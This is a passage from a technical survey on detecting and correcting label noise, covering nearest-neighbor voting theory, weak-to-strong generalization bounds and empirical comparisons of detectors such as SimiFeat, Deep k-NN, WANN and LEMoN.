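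### Error rates that vary with the input

To cover instance-dependent noise, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, let both error rates depend on the input and asked when the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. This holds at an input x if τ₊(x) + τ₋(x) is less than 1 and

(τ₊(x) − τ₋(x)) / ((2η(x) − 1)(1 − τ₊(x) − τ₋(x))) < 1

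If the two error rates are equal at x, the left side is 0 and the condition holds. Blurred photos can then have 45% label errors and sharp ones 5% without changing the best answer anywhere. If the rates differ, the condition is hardest to meet near the class border, where 2η − 1 is small. For the annotator who misses 40% of favorable reviews, the left side is 3.3 at η = 0.6, so the condition fails, but it holds at η = 0.9, where the left side is 0.83.

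Their theorem also bounds a classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. If the two label error rates are equal at every input and never exceed τ*, the excess error on true labels is at most the excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2τ*. This multiplies the excess error on noisy labels by 2.5 when the worst-case rate is 30% and by 10 when it is 45%. A single region with a high label error rate can therefore make the bound loose for the whole dataset, even if the average rate is low.

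For the nearest-neighbor vote, Cannings and colleagues got a more exact result. With symmetric noise, smooth class borders, at least five dimensions and some further conditions, the excess error is approximately

B₁ / (k(1 − 2τ)²) + B₂ (k/n)^(4/d)

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, and B₁ and B₂ depend on the data. The first term comes from chance in the vote, and the second from neighbors that are too far away. Noise multiplies the first term by 6.25 at τ = 0.3 and by 25 at τ = 0.4, but it doesn't affect the second. The right response to noise is therefore a larger k. In five dimensions at 30% noise, the best k is 2.8 times as large as without noise, and the resulting excess error is 2.3 times as large.

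They illustrated the theory with two overlapping bell curves, one containing 90% of the points, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. With more data, the neighbor vote's error rate approached the lowest possible, 7.0%. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, did not, because the method estimates each class's share of the data from the labels, and the flips raised the smaller class's apparent share from 10% to 34%.

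Mislabeling can improve the vote. Suppose 60% of tumors with a certain appearance are malignant, and doctors recognize all of these but also call half of the benign ones malignant. Then 20% of the labels are wrong, but 80% are "malignant" instead of 60%, so a vote among a few neighbors is more likely to give the Bayes-optimal answer, "malignant". Cannings and colleagues proved that the vote improves when errors near the class border favor the more likely class strongly enough.

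### Errors in arbitrary places

These results all treat errors as random draws. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020), which introduced the deep k-nearest-neighbor filter, instead adds an arbitrary set of mislabeled points to n clean ones and studies how far apart the mislabeled points must be. Let S be the smallest distance between any two mislabeled points, and D the number of dimensions. The theorem covers all examples whose η is at least some margin Δ from one half. With high probability, the vote agrees with such an example's label if and only if the label is Bayes-optimal.

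This holds for a range of k. The lower limit is proportional to log n / Δ², so that random variation averages out. The upper limit is proportional to n times S^D or to n times a power of Δ, whichever is smaller. S matters because a neighborhood of k examples occupies a volume roughly proportional to k/n. If the mislabeled points are far enough apart, only a few fit into that volume, and the clean points outnumber them.

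The condition is very strict because the closest pair determines S. If a dataset contains the same review twice, with the same wrong label, S is 0 and no k qualifies, even if every other label is correct. The condition also limits the number of errors, because only so many points at least S apart fit into a bounded space. Combined with the upper limit, this means the number of errors can be at most proportional to n/k. Since k must grow with log n, a fixed error rate such as 30% violates the condition once the dataset is large enough, so the theorem suits rare, scattered errors better than heavy random noise.

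The spacing of mislabeled points also matters in practice. Bahri and colleagues placed 100 of them on a square grid among 100 clean points drawn from two bell curves, then classified new points by their 10 nearest neighbors. Accuracy fell as the grid became tighter, and restoring it took more clean points.

### How many neighbors to ask

A larger k averages out the noise but reaches across class borders. Proposition 4.1 in the SimiFeat paper by Zhu and colleagues combines the two effects for a problem with two classes and error rates of at most τ:

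P(vote is correct) ≥ (1 − δ_k) × P(fewer than half of k + 1 labels are wrong)

The first factor is clusterability, which falls as k grows. The second mostly rises with k. It is the same kind of sum as in the calculation with 11 neighbors, except that the example's own label is one of the votes.

Zhu and colleagues compare k = 5 with k = 20 at 40% noise. For k = 5 there are six labels, and at most two may be wrong:

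0.6⁶ + 6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵ + 15 × 0.4² × 0.6⁴ = 0.544

For k = 20 there are 21 labels, at most ten may be wrong, and the sum is 0.826, so the second factor is 1.52 times as large as for k = 5. If δ₅ is 0.2, the guarantee for k = 5 is 0.8 × 0.544 = 0.435. The guarantee for k = 20 is better only if (1 − δ₂₀) × 0.826 exceeds 0.435. This requires δ₂₀ to be below 0.47, which means that at least 53% of the larger neighborhoods must be pure.

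The comparison slightly understates the case for small neighborhoods, because the six labels at k = 5 can split three to three, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. Five labels can't tie, so k = 4 does better than k = 5, with a second factor of 0.683. Even if δ₄ were as high as 0.2, the guarantee would be 0.546, and k = 20 would beat it only if δ₂₀ were below 0.34. With two classes, an even k makes sense because the total number of votes is then odd.

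The guarantee is also very cautious. The value 0.435 is worse than a coin toss because the formula counts any neighborhood with even one member of the other class as a wrong vote. Yet if 2 of 20 neighbors belong to the other class, the probability of a correct vote at 40% noise falls only from 83% to 78%. The formula is more useful for showing how the best k changes than for predicting accuracy.

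On CIFAR-10, the bound rose and then fell as k increased for most of the image models that Zhu and colleagues tried. The exception was a model trained on the true labels, whose neighborhoods stayed pure at every k they tested. So the better a strong model separates the classes, the more neighbors the vote can safely use and the more noise it can tolerate.

### Dimension

The convergence rates show how much harder the vote's task becomes as the number of dimensions grows. Reeve and Kabán's analysis bounds the gap between the observed share of "favorable" labels around a point and the true η̃ there by

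√(log(3/δ) / (2k)) + ω(2k/n)^λ

with probability at least 1 − δ (this δ is a chosen failure probability, unrelated to δ_k). The first term is again chance, and the second is distance. The constants ω and λ describe how smoothly η varies. If the data fill a d-dimensional region fairly evenly and η has a limited slope, λ is 1/d. The best k is then proportional to n^(2/(d+2)), and the error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times as much in 2 dimensions and about 4 million times as much in 20. Embeddings often have hundreds of entries, so if the data really filled that many dimensions, no dataset would be large enough.

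In *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data*, Shubham, Karjol and colleagues (2026) apply Bahri and colleagues' theorem to the cut statistic and conclude that in sufficiently high dimension the guarantee fails for every value of k. They also show that if rotating an input or reordering its parts never changes its class, a representation that gives all these versions the same vector restores the guarantee by removing the irrelevant variation. The proof is for an idealized representation with known symmetries, but it fits the idea that a good embedding helps by discarding differences unrelated to the label.

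Reeve and Kabán's bound doesn't depend directly on the number of coordinates either. Their smoothness condition measures the distance between two points roughly by the share of the data that lies between them. If a strong model places favorable and unfavorable reviews in two well-separated clusters, a review's k nearest neighbors share its true label until k approaches the size of a cluster, whether the embedding has 10 coordinates or 1,000. The discouraging rates apply when η changes gradually across a space that the data fill in every direction. None of these proofs can show which case a real embedding resembles, so that has to be tested empirically.

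### Classifying a point and flagging a label

Most of these theorems show that the vote approaches the Bayes classifier on new points, which is not enough for checking labels. For the two bell curves, the lowest possible error rate is 7%. Suppose there is enough data for the vote to equal the Bayes classifier. No classifier could do better on new points, but even if every label is correct, the vote wrongly flags 7% of them.

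The tumor example shows that the two goals can conflict. The doctors' errors made the vote better at classifying new tumors, but those errors are nearly impossible to find by comparing each label with its neighbors' labels. When a benign tumor is labeled "malignant", 80% of its neighbors are also labeled "malignant", so it passes, while a correctly labeled benign tumor gets flagged.

Bahri and colleagues' theorem comes closest to what flagging requires, because it is about the labels in the dataset and holds for all examples outside the margin at once. But it identifies labels that are not Bayes-optimal, which are the same as the wrong labels only where the embedding determines the class.

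Zhu and colleagues proved a bound on the F1 score of SimiFeat's ranking. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of wrong labels that get flagged. Suppose 100 examples with a given label are wrong and the method flags the 100 with the lowest scores. If at most 5 correct labels score below the highest-scoring wrong one, at most 5 flags are mistakes, and F1 is at least 0.95. The theorem bounds how likely such an overlap is, assuming that the scores of correct and wrong labels cluster around two averages that are far enough apart. That assumption is most of what one would want to prove. The bound also gets weaker as errors become rarer, because its error term grows with the ratio of correct labels to wrong ones.

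Filtering labels before training demands less than either task, since the filter only has to leave a cleaner set behind. If a share α of the "favorable" labels is wrong and the vote is right with probability q in both classes, Shubham and colleagues' formula for the share of errors among the labels that pass becomes

α(1 − q) / (α(1 − q) + (1 − α)q)

With α = 0.3 and q = 0.92, the filter keeps two thirds of the examples, and about 3.5% of the kept labels are wrong. Whether the lower error share is worth the lost examples depends on the model trained afterward, but a bound that Lang and colleagues proved for such models favors filtering. In that bound, the excess error is proportional to 1 / (1 − the sum of the two classes' error shares) and to 1 / √(number of examples). Filtering reduces the product of these factors from 2.5 to 1.3, on a scale where clean labels on the full dataset give 1.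 With balanced classes, any vote that is right more than half the time in each class lowers the share of errors. The formula assumes that the vote is as reliable around wrong labels as around correct ones, which is false when neighbors share the same mistake.

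## What is proved when a weaker model makes the errors

Most of the theorems in the previous section treat label errors as random draws. But a weak model's label is a fixed function of the input, so its mistakes can fill a whole region, as with the kettle rule and the word "broke".

### When neighbors repeat one another's mistakes

With 11 neighbors and independent errors at a rate of 30%, the majority label was right 92% of the time. If the errors are instead fully shared, an example and its neighbors are either all labeled correctly or all mislabeled. All 11 neighbors then agree with every label, and the chance that the label is right stays at 70%. The formula for independent errors would put the odds that it is right at (7/3)¹², about 26,000 to 1, instead of the true 7 to 3. Adding neighbors would increase this overestimate.

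Partly shared errors can be worse. Suppose a confusing instruction leads annotators to mislabel every review in a region containing 10% of the reviews, and they mislabel the rest independently 22% of the time. The overall error rate is again about 30%. A review and its 11 neighbors all have the right label with probability 0.9 × 0.78¹², or 4.6%, and all have the wrong label with probability 10%. So when a review and its neighbors all have the same label, that label is wrong more than two thirds of the time.

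*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) rejects random-noise models for this setting because the weak model's probability of error at any given input is either 0 or 1. The theorem by Cannings and colleagues lets error rates vary with the input, but it requires the rates for the two classes to sum to less than 1 at each input. This condition fails wherever the weak model is certain to be wrong.

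### Expansion

Lang and colleagues instead ask what would stop a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. They consider one true class at a time, such as the favorable reviews, and let α be the fraction of that class with wrong labels, which must be below one half. Their answer uses three definitions.

A neighborhood N(x) is a set of examples related to x, such as everything within some distance of x in an embedding space, or every paraphrase of a text. The relation has to be symmetric, meaning that if y is in N(x), then x is in N(y). Lists of k nearest neighbors don't guarantee this, since an outlying review's list can include a central review whose own list doesn't include the outlying one.

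Robustness measures how consistently a classifier f gives neighboring examples the same answer. Let r(f, x) be the probability that f gives x and a random neighbor of x different answers. The classifier is η-robust at x if r(f, x) is at most η. With η = 0, f must give x and all its neighbors the same answer, which is too strict a requirement for real models. Average-case robustness only requires r(f, x) to be small on average. If the average is 1%, at most 10% of examples can have r(f, x) above 10%.

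Expansion describes how correctly labeled and mislabeled examples connect. Take any set U that contains more than a share q of the correctly labeled examples. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every such set,

P(N(U) | mislabeled) > c × P(U | correctly labeled)

The left side is the share of mislabeled examples that have a neighbor in U. If c is 0.8 and U contains 90% of the correctly labeled favorable reviews, more than 72% of the mislabeled ones have a neighbor in U. If the mislabeled reviews are neighbors only of one another, c is 0. Expansion mainly requires mislabeled examples to have many correctly labeled neighbors. This requirement applies only to sets U that some version of the student could get right, so expansion depends on the student as well as the data.

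### The correction bound

Suppose the student is robust with η = 0, and let U be the correctly labeled examples that it classifies correctly. The student gives the neighbors of U the same answers. Those neighbors have the same true class, so the answers are right for them too, even where the weak labels are wrong. Expansion guarantees that U has many wrongly labeled neighbors, so the student must contradict many wrong labels. If it rarely disagrees with the weak labels overall, it can contradict only a few correct ones.

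The resulting bound is

student's error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] × R + D + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here R is the share of examples where the student is not robust, and D is the share where it disagrees with the weak labels. The last term is the weak error rate, reduced in proportion to expansion. Without expansion or robustness, we could only say that the student's error is at most D + α, because the student is right wherever it agrees with a correct label.

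For α = 0.3, c = 1, and a fully robust student that disagrees with 30% of the labels, the bound is 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.15. This is half the supervisor's error rate, whereas D + α is 0.6. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives 0, meaning that every disagreement must be a correction. The theorem also requires a reasonable fit, which here means that the student is non-robust or disagrees with the weak label on at most 40% of examples.

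A student that copies every label has D = 0, but the theorem doesn't give it too good a bound. The student gives two neighbors different answers wherever one has a correct label and the other a wrong one. With good expansion there are many such pairs, so either R is large or the theorem doesn't apply.

Lang and colleagues require a stronger form of expansion for students that are only robust on average. The neighborhood of U must still cover enough mislabeled examples after a small fraction η of U's links is removed, so that the coverage can't all come from a few unusual links.

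None of this shows that a neighborhood score identifies the wrong labels. The theorem bounds the trained student's error rate over a whole class. It can also hold where a vote would fail: with a perfectly robust student, a mislabeled review needs only one suitable neighbor, while a vote needs a majority. (A theorem for DC-W2S, a method for filtering weak labels, assumes label-consistent neighborhoods.)

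### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their assumptions on IMDb film reviews. Their rule counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" in a review and labels it by whichever occurs more often. The rule labels only 6% of reviews. The student is a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

Expansion is hard to measure because a finite sample may contain no two reviews that count as neighbors. The researchers therefore generated paraphrases to serve as neighbors. One negative review called watching the film "an incredible burden". A model paraphrased it without "incredible", and GPT-4 then rewrote the paraphrase to include "horrible". The rule mislabels the original but labels the rewrite correctly. A classifier trained on true labels rejected paraphrases that seemed to change the opinion,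 so measuring expansion this way requires true labels that someone cleaning weak labels wouldn't have.

Finding the set U with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained the student five times on different subsets and kept the lowest c. An untested version of the student could have a lower c, but Lang and colleagues proved that expansion measured on a sample can't be much better than the true expansion if the sample is large relative to the student's complexity. The table gives the results for reviews that the rule labeled. The student's figures come from the worst of the five runs.

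| True class | Wrong rule labels (α) | Expansion (c) | Student disagrees with rule (D) | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separates negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, from positive reviews, where it did not in its worst run. Averaged over the five runs, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 95.5% on negative reviews and from 67.1% to 69.1% on positive ones, though the second change is well within the variation between runs.

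The bounds in the table leave out the robustness term, so they are not guarantees. In the tighter version used here, each 10% of reviews that were non-robust would add about 2 percentage points to the bound for the negative class and 6 to the bound for the positive class. The bound for negative reviews would stay below the rule's error rate until about a quarter of them were non-robust. The measured c is also not direct evidence about distances between embeddings, because the neighbors were paraphrases.

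These figures also show that a student's error rate can't replace a check of each label. Suppose we flag every label the student contradicts, and assume the figures in each row come from a single run. Among negative reviews, about 80% of the flags would be right, and we would catch 86% of the wrong labels. Among positive reviews, slightly under half of the flags would be right, and we would catch about 40% of the wrong labels.

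The student's accuracy depended heavily on how the reviews were represented. A student given only word counts reproduced the rule exactly on the reviews the rule covered and labeled all the others negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. A student given SentenceBERT embeddings reached 81.8% from the same labels. With true labels, the word-count student reached 84.9% and the SentenceBERT student 89.4%. Word counts carry enough information to classify opinion well, but they also make the rule very easy to learn. A useful representation therefore has to make the concept easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

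### Examples with two kinds of evidence

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes that a mislabeled example's correctly labeled neighbors come from overlap points, which are examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a pattern only the strong model can use.

Suppose a weak model recognizes words like "wonderful" but not indirect praise. It correctly labels "Wonderful kettle, my sister keeps trying to steal it" because of the word "wonderful". This review is an overlap point because it contains both an easy pattern and a hard one. The weak model can only guess the label of "My sister keeps trying to steal it", which contains only the hard pattern. A strong model trained on enough overlap points can learn that trying to steal a product indicates praise, and then correct the weak model's label for the second review.

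Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion theorem to this case. Let ε be the weak model's error rate on examples with only the hard pattern, and let c measure expansion from correctly labeled overlap points to the mislabeled hard-only ones. On the hard-only examples, the bound is

student's error ≤ D + ε − 2cε(1 − D′ − R′)

D is the student's disagreement with the weak labels on these examples. D′ is its disagreement on the correctly labeled overlap points, and R′ is its non-robust share on those points. If ε = 0.4, c = 0.9, D = 0.4, and D′ and R′ are 0, the student's error is at most 0.08. If the overlap points don't connect to the mislabeled examples, c is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

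In practice nobody knows which examples are overlap points, so Shin and colleagues estimate which ones are. They classify an example as hard-only if the weak model has low confidence on it. Among the rest, they treat an example as an overlap point if its last-layer activations are similar to those of some hard-only example. They set the cutoffs for confidence and similarity with an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the sorted scores.

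The researchers then trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on labels from Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion, using 19 language datasets and varying the share of detected overlap points. Accuracy generally rose with that share. With too few overlap points, Llama could do worse than Qwen, and with many it sometimes approached the accuracy of a model trained on true labels. Part of the gain may come from cleaner labels, because the detector excludes low-confidence examples from the overlap set. A simulation with known patterns gives more direct evidence for the mechanism. As the researchers added overlap points, most of the improvement over the weak model came on the hard-only examples.

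### Which mistakes the embeddings can expose

A weak model's mistakes usually cluster in its own representation, because it gives the same label to inputs it can't distinguish. But neighborhood agreement is computed in the strong model's space, so its reliability depends on whether the mistakes also cluster there.

If the strong model's embedding space arranges kettle reviews mostly by opinion and only slightly by whether they mention a previous kettle, the favorable reviews that mention a broken one will be scattered among the other favorable reviews, and the mistakes will look random in that space. If the strong model instead groups those reviews together, as in the earlier kettle example, the mistakes are clustered in both models' spaces, and the neighbors have the same wrong labels.

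Mistakes can also be partly clustered. Suppose 20% of favorable reviews are mislabeled, and one of them has 11 neighbors, all truly favorable. If the mistakes are scattered, about 20% of the neighbors' labels are wrong too, and a majority vote exposes the mistake with probability 99%. That probability falls to 75% if 40% of the labels nearby are wrong, to 25% if 60% are, and to 1% if 80% are, although the overall error rate is 20% in every case.

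*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) analyzes a favorable case in a linear model. In its example, a weak model identifies car brands by the car's design and a strong model uses the logo. Noise in the weak model's training data causes mistakes that are related to design but almost unrelated to logos, so they act like independent label noise when the strong model is trained on the weak labels. The resulting error in the strong model shrinks in proportion to d/N, where d is the effective number of dimensions it uses for the task and N is the number of weak labels. But this result covers only mistakes caused by noisy training data. A keyword rule's mistakes come from what the rule ignores, and may be related to features that the strong model represents.

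Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more general account, again for linear classifiers on fixed embeddings. They describe each model by a kernel, a table of the inner products (cosine similarities without the rescaling) between the embeddings of every pair of examples. They keep only the main directions of variation in the embeddings. The student does not reproduce mistakes that don't align with the strong model's kernel, even if it fits every wrong label in its training set. The mistakes that hold it back lie in the overlap between what the weak model's main directions miss and what the strong model's cover. The size of this overlap, which can be computed without true labels, correlated strongly with students' performance across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

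This result concerns trained students, but it suggests that neighbor checks might fail even when the strong model represents sarcasm. The strong model might place sarcastic complaints next to plain ones, whose correct labels would then expose the weak model's mistakes. Or it might group all the sarcastic reviews together. A weak model that labels sarcasm by its literal meaning would then give the whole group the same wrong label, and comparing neighbors would not reveal the errors.

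Scattering the mistakes isn't enough by itself, either. Random embeddings would scatter every mistake, but they would scatter the two classes as well.

No score computed only from the embeddings and the weak labels can find mistakes that are clustered in both spaces. If 50 reviews form a tight cluster and are all labeled "unfavorable", they could all be unfavorable, or they could all be favorable and mislabeled. The embeddings and labels would be identical in both cases, so the score would be too. Telling the cases apart takes other evidence, such as a few true labels or a second supervisor with different weaknesses.

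A student that beats its supervisor doesn't prove that the mistakes could be detected from neighboring examples, either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with exactly the same capacity as its teacher. The student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly from a limited number of weak labels, whatever its embeddings are like. The length of training can matter too. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a simple image network teaching a more flexible one. With abundant data, the student corrected labels early in training, but further training could then make it worse.

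Xue and colleagues criticize the expansion theory for explaining correction only by the student's failure to fit wrong labels. A student can also memorize every wrong label and still classify new examples well, which is known as benign overfitting. Comparing its predictions with its training labels would then reveal none of the wrong ones.

### Asking the strong model for new labels

The strong model's own answers are another source of evidence. Label refinement puts examples with weak labels in the strong model's prompt and uses the new labels it produces as training data, instead of averaging labels over neighbors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, refinement leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

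They assume that the strong model's behavior is a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas, and that the desired behavior uses the same concepts in other proportions. The weak labels reflect the desired proportions but add the weak model's own biases. When the strong model reads the weak examples, it infers which concept they come from and answers accordingly. The probability that a refined label comes from concept k is therefore

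sum over k′ of P(desired concept is k′) × P(model infers k when it should infer k′)

If the desired persona is always polite but the strong model infers "polite" only 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from another persona. Producing more labels this way doesn't change that percentage.

Refinement can still help a lot. When the strong model corrects one weak label at a time, a wrong concept's influence falls exponentially with the squared gap between the weak label the model would predict from that concept and the one the right concept produces. Refinement works poorly when the weak model's bias makes its labels differ from those the strong model would predict from the right concept. Direct training on weak labels also leaves a permanent error in this framework. This is consistent with Lang and colleagues' bound, which rests on different assumptions and doesn't guarantee that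 the student's error goes to zero.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does converge to the desired behavior. It learns the concepts from the strong model and their proportions from the weak labels, then matches the two. The matching requires the weak model's version of each concept to be more like the strong model's version of the same concept than like any other concept.

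They tried an approximate version on a small persona task, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. They clustered its responses, picked the cluster closest to the weak data by cosine similarity, and finetuned the model on that cluster. Training directly on weak labels reduced accuracy, and refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The clustering version preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. It uses the weak data only to choose a cluster, so individual mistakes do no harm unless together they cause it to choose the wrong one.

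## Tests with labels known to be wrong

Researchers can test a neighbor check most directly on a dataset whose true labels they know. They corrupt some of the labels, or pay people to relabel the data in a hurry, and count how many of the errors the check finds without access to the true labels. They usually report the F1 score, which is high only when the check flags most of the wrong labels and few correct ones.

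F1 needs a yardstick, because a detector with no skill can score surprisingly well. Flagging every label catches all the errors, and the flags are right as often as labels are wrong. If the share of wrong labels is η (unrelated to the function η(x) in the proofs), then

F1 = 2η / (1 + η)

Flagging every label as wrong gives an F1 of 0.28 at 16% noise, 0.46 at 30%, 0.57 at 40% and 0.75 at 60%. In *LEMON*, Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025) attached the wrong radiology reports to 40% of a set of chest X-rays, and three of the detectors they tried ranked the pairs no better than chance. All three still got an F1 of 0.57, because the best cutoff for a chance-level ranking is to flag every pair.

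### SimiFeat against trained detectors

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues tested SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training photos. They used three kinds of artificial label errors, as well as labels from paid crowdworkers, who got about 16% wrong on CIFAR-10's ten classes and 40% wrong on CIFAR-100's hundred.

The competing detectors all train on the weak labels. Confident learning flags labels that the trained network gives a low probability. TracIn measures how strongly training on an example affects the network's prediction for that example. CORES filters out suspicious examples during training, and Deep k-NN compares neighbors at the trained network's output layer. In the first comparison, these detectors trained a network from scratch, while SimiFeat used a self-supervised network of the same design. In the second, every method used frozen CLIP embeddings, and the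 competitors trained only a linear layer on them.

The table gives F1 scores for SimiFeat's ranking version and, in each row, for whichever trained detector did best.

| Errors | Flag everything | Best trained, from scratch | SimiFeat, self-supervised | Best trained, on CLIP | SimiFeat, on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human, 16% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 60% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
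| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 30% | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent, 40% | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, human, 40% | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 60% | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric, 30% | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent, 40% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

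With self-supervised features, SimiFeat beat every trained detector in six of the eight rows and lost to CORES in the other two. On human errors, it led by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. When every method used CLIP embeddings, that lead shrank to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and disappeared on CIFAR-100. Most of the original lead therefore seems to have come from the embeddings rather than the neighbor check.

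SimiFeat was more consistent, though. The detector in the "best trained" columns changes from row to row, and someone cleaning a real dataset doesn't know which row applies. On CLIP embeddings, CORES scored 0.97 on CIFAR-10's symmetric errors and 0.12 on its asymmetric ones. In the first comparison, six of the sixteen results from trained detectors on CIFAR-100 were worse than flagging everything. Some were close to zero, probably because the detector flagged hardly anything.

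Zhu and colleagues also tested SimiFeat on Clothing1M, a million clothing photos with unreliable labels from the web. Nobody has the true labels for the whole set, so they measured the accuracy of a network trained on the photos that SimiFeat kept. Without filtering, the network reached 70.3% in its best epoch. Filtering with CLIP embeddings removed 30% of the photos and raised accuracy to 72.5%. Filtering instead with embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained briefly on the weak labels raised accuracy to 73.6%.

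Sampling equally often from each labeled class had nearly the same effect as the CLIP filter. It raised the unfiltered network to 72.2%. Adding one of the two filters raised this to 73.0%, a gain of 0.8 points, and adding the other raised it to 74.0%, a gain of 1.8 points. The larger gain required an embedding already trained on the weak labels.

### Filtering in a network trained on the errors

Two years earlier, Bahri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN by measuring the error rate of a network retrained on the filtered data, instead of counting detected label errors. They trained a preliminary network, removed every example whose label differed from the majority among its neighbors at the output layer (500 neighbors for image data), and trained again. They repeated this at eleven noise rates from 0 to 100% and scored each method by the area under its curve of test error against noise rate,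 where lower is better.

In one set of experiments, 5% of the labels were trusted and the errors were uniformly random. Filtering reduced the area from 2.75 to 0.40 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and from 6.74 to 5.03 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it made the result slightly worse, raising the area from 9.29 to 9.57. The trusted labels probably contributed to the improvements, because the method trains its preliminary network on those labels alone whenever that gives better results on held-out trusted examples. At very high noise rates, the method is in effect checking the noisy labels with a model trained only on trusted ones.

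Filtering was weaker on CIFAR-10 when each class's wrong labels all named the same other class. Without any trusted labels, it was only average on CIFAR-100. Bahri and colleagues suspect that the output layer's 100 dimensions caused this, but later neighbor checks worked well in embeddings with 1,024 dimensions. A simpler possible cause is the number of neighbors. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photos per class, so a photo's 500 nearest neighbors must include other classes even in a perfect representation.

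### Voting in frozen embeddings

Di Salvo and colleagues measured how accurately WANN, with its votes weighted by reliability, classifies new images using noisy labels. They didn't score detection either. They compared WANN with linear layers trained on the same frozen DINOv2 embeddings with fourteen different loss functions, most of them designed to resist noise.

With plenty of data, the methods were close. On CIFAR-10 photos with 40% human errors, WANN reached 97.2%, the best linear layer 98.3%, and a linear layer with the ordinary loss 93.2%. On CIFAR-100 with the same error rate, the figures were 85.4%, 86.3% and 83.1%. With little data, WANN did much better than the linear layers. With 50 CIFAR-10 photos per class and 60% symmetric noise, it reached 93.1%, while the best linear layer reached 85.3% and the one with the ordinary loss 68.4%. WANN takes a vote, which has almost nothing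 to fit, while a linear layer has to fit a thousand weights per class to labels that are mostly wrong.

The embedding mattered more than the choice between voting and training. When Di Salvo and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a network of similar size trained on ImageNet, WANN's accuracy with 40% human labeling errors dropped to 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 71.0% on CIFAR-100, several points behind the best linear layers.

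WANN picks neighbors by distance alone, so ten nearly identical photos get ten votes. *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels* (Bozkurt and Ortega, 2025) instead uses non-negative kernel neighborhoods. These approximate an example's embedding as a weighted sum of nearby ones, with no negative weights, and a neighbor gets no weight if a closer one lies in much the same direction. Bozkurt and Ortega also estimate reliability with methods that can rely less on distance as noise increases. On CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST, a set of skin photographs, their methods were more robust than ordinary neighbor votes and recent adaptive ones. Fewer redundant votes might also help when near-duplicates share a wrong label, though a larger group of varied examples with the same error would still outvote correctly labeled neighbors.

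### From class labels to captions

Counting matching labels is impossible when the labels are sentences, because two correct captions are almost never identical. LEMoN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces matches with distances. It uses CLIP, which places images and texts in one space, and adds up three terms:

score = d(image, caption) + β × s_image + γ × s_text

Here d is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and a high score is suspicious. The first term measures how badly the caption fits its own image. For s_image, LEMoN finds the k nearest images and averages, over these neighbors,

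d(caption, neighbor's caption) × exp(−τ₁ × d(image, neighbor's image)) × exp(−τ₂ × d(neighbor's image, neighbor's caption))

The first exponential gives less weight to distant neighbors, and the second gives less weight to neighbors whose own captions fit badly and may be wrong. The last term of the score, s_text, does the same in reverse by finding the nearest captions and comparing their images.

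Suppose a photo of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The caption fits the image badly, the nearest images show trains and have captions about trains, and the nearest captions belong to photos of planes, so all three terms are high. For ordinary class labels, the distance between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Without the other terms and weights, the score is 1 minus the neighborhood agreement.

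The next table covers four datasets with class labels and four with captions. It shows the probability, in percent, that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where chance is 50. The tuned version of LEMoN uses constants chosen using validation examples with known errors, and the fixed version uses the same constants for every dataset. The last column excludes a captioning model that had been trained on clean captions.

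| Dataset | Image–text fit alone | Image neighbors alone | LEMoN, fixed | LEMoN, tuned | Best trained on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 92.3 |
| miniImageNet | 89.3 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 69.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
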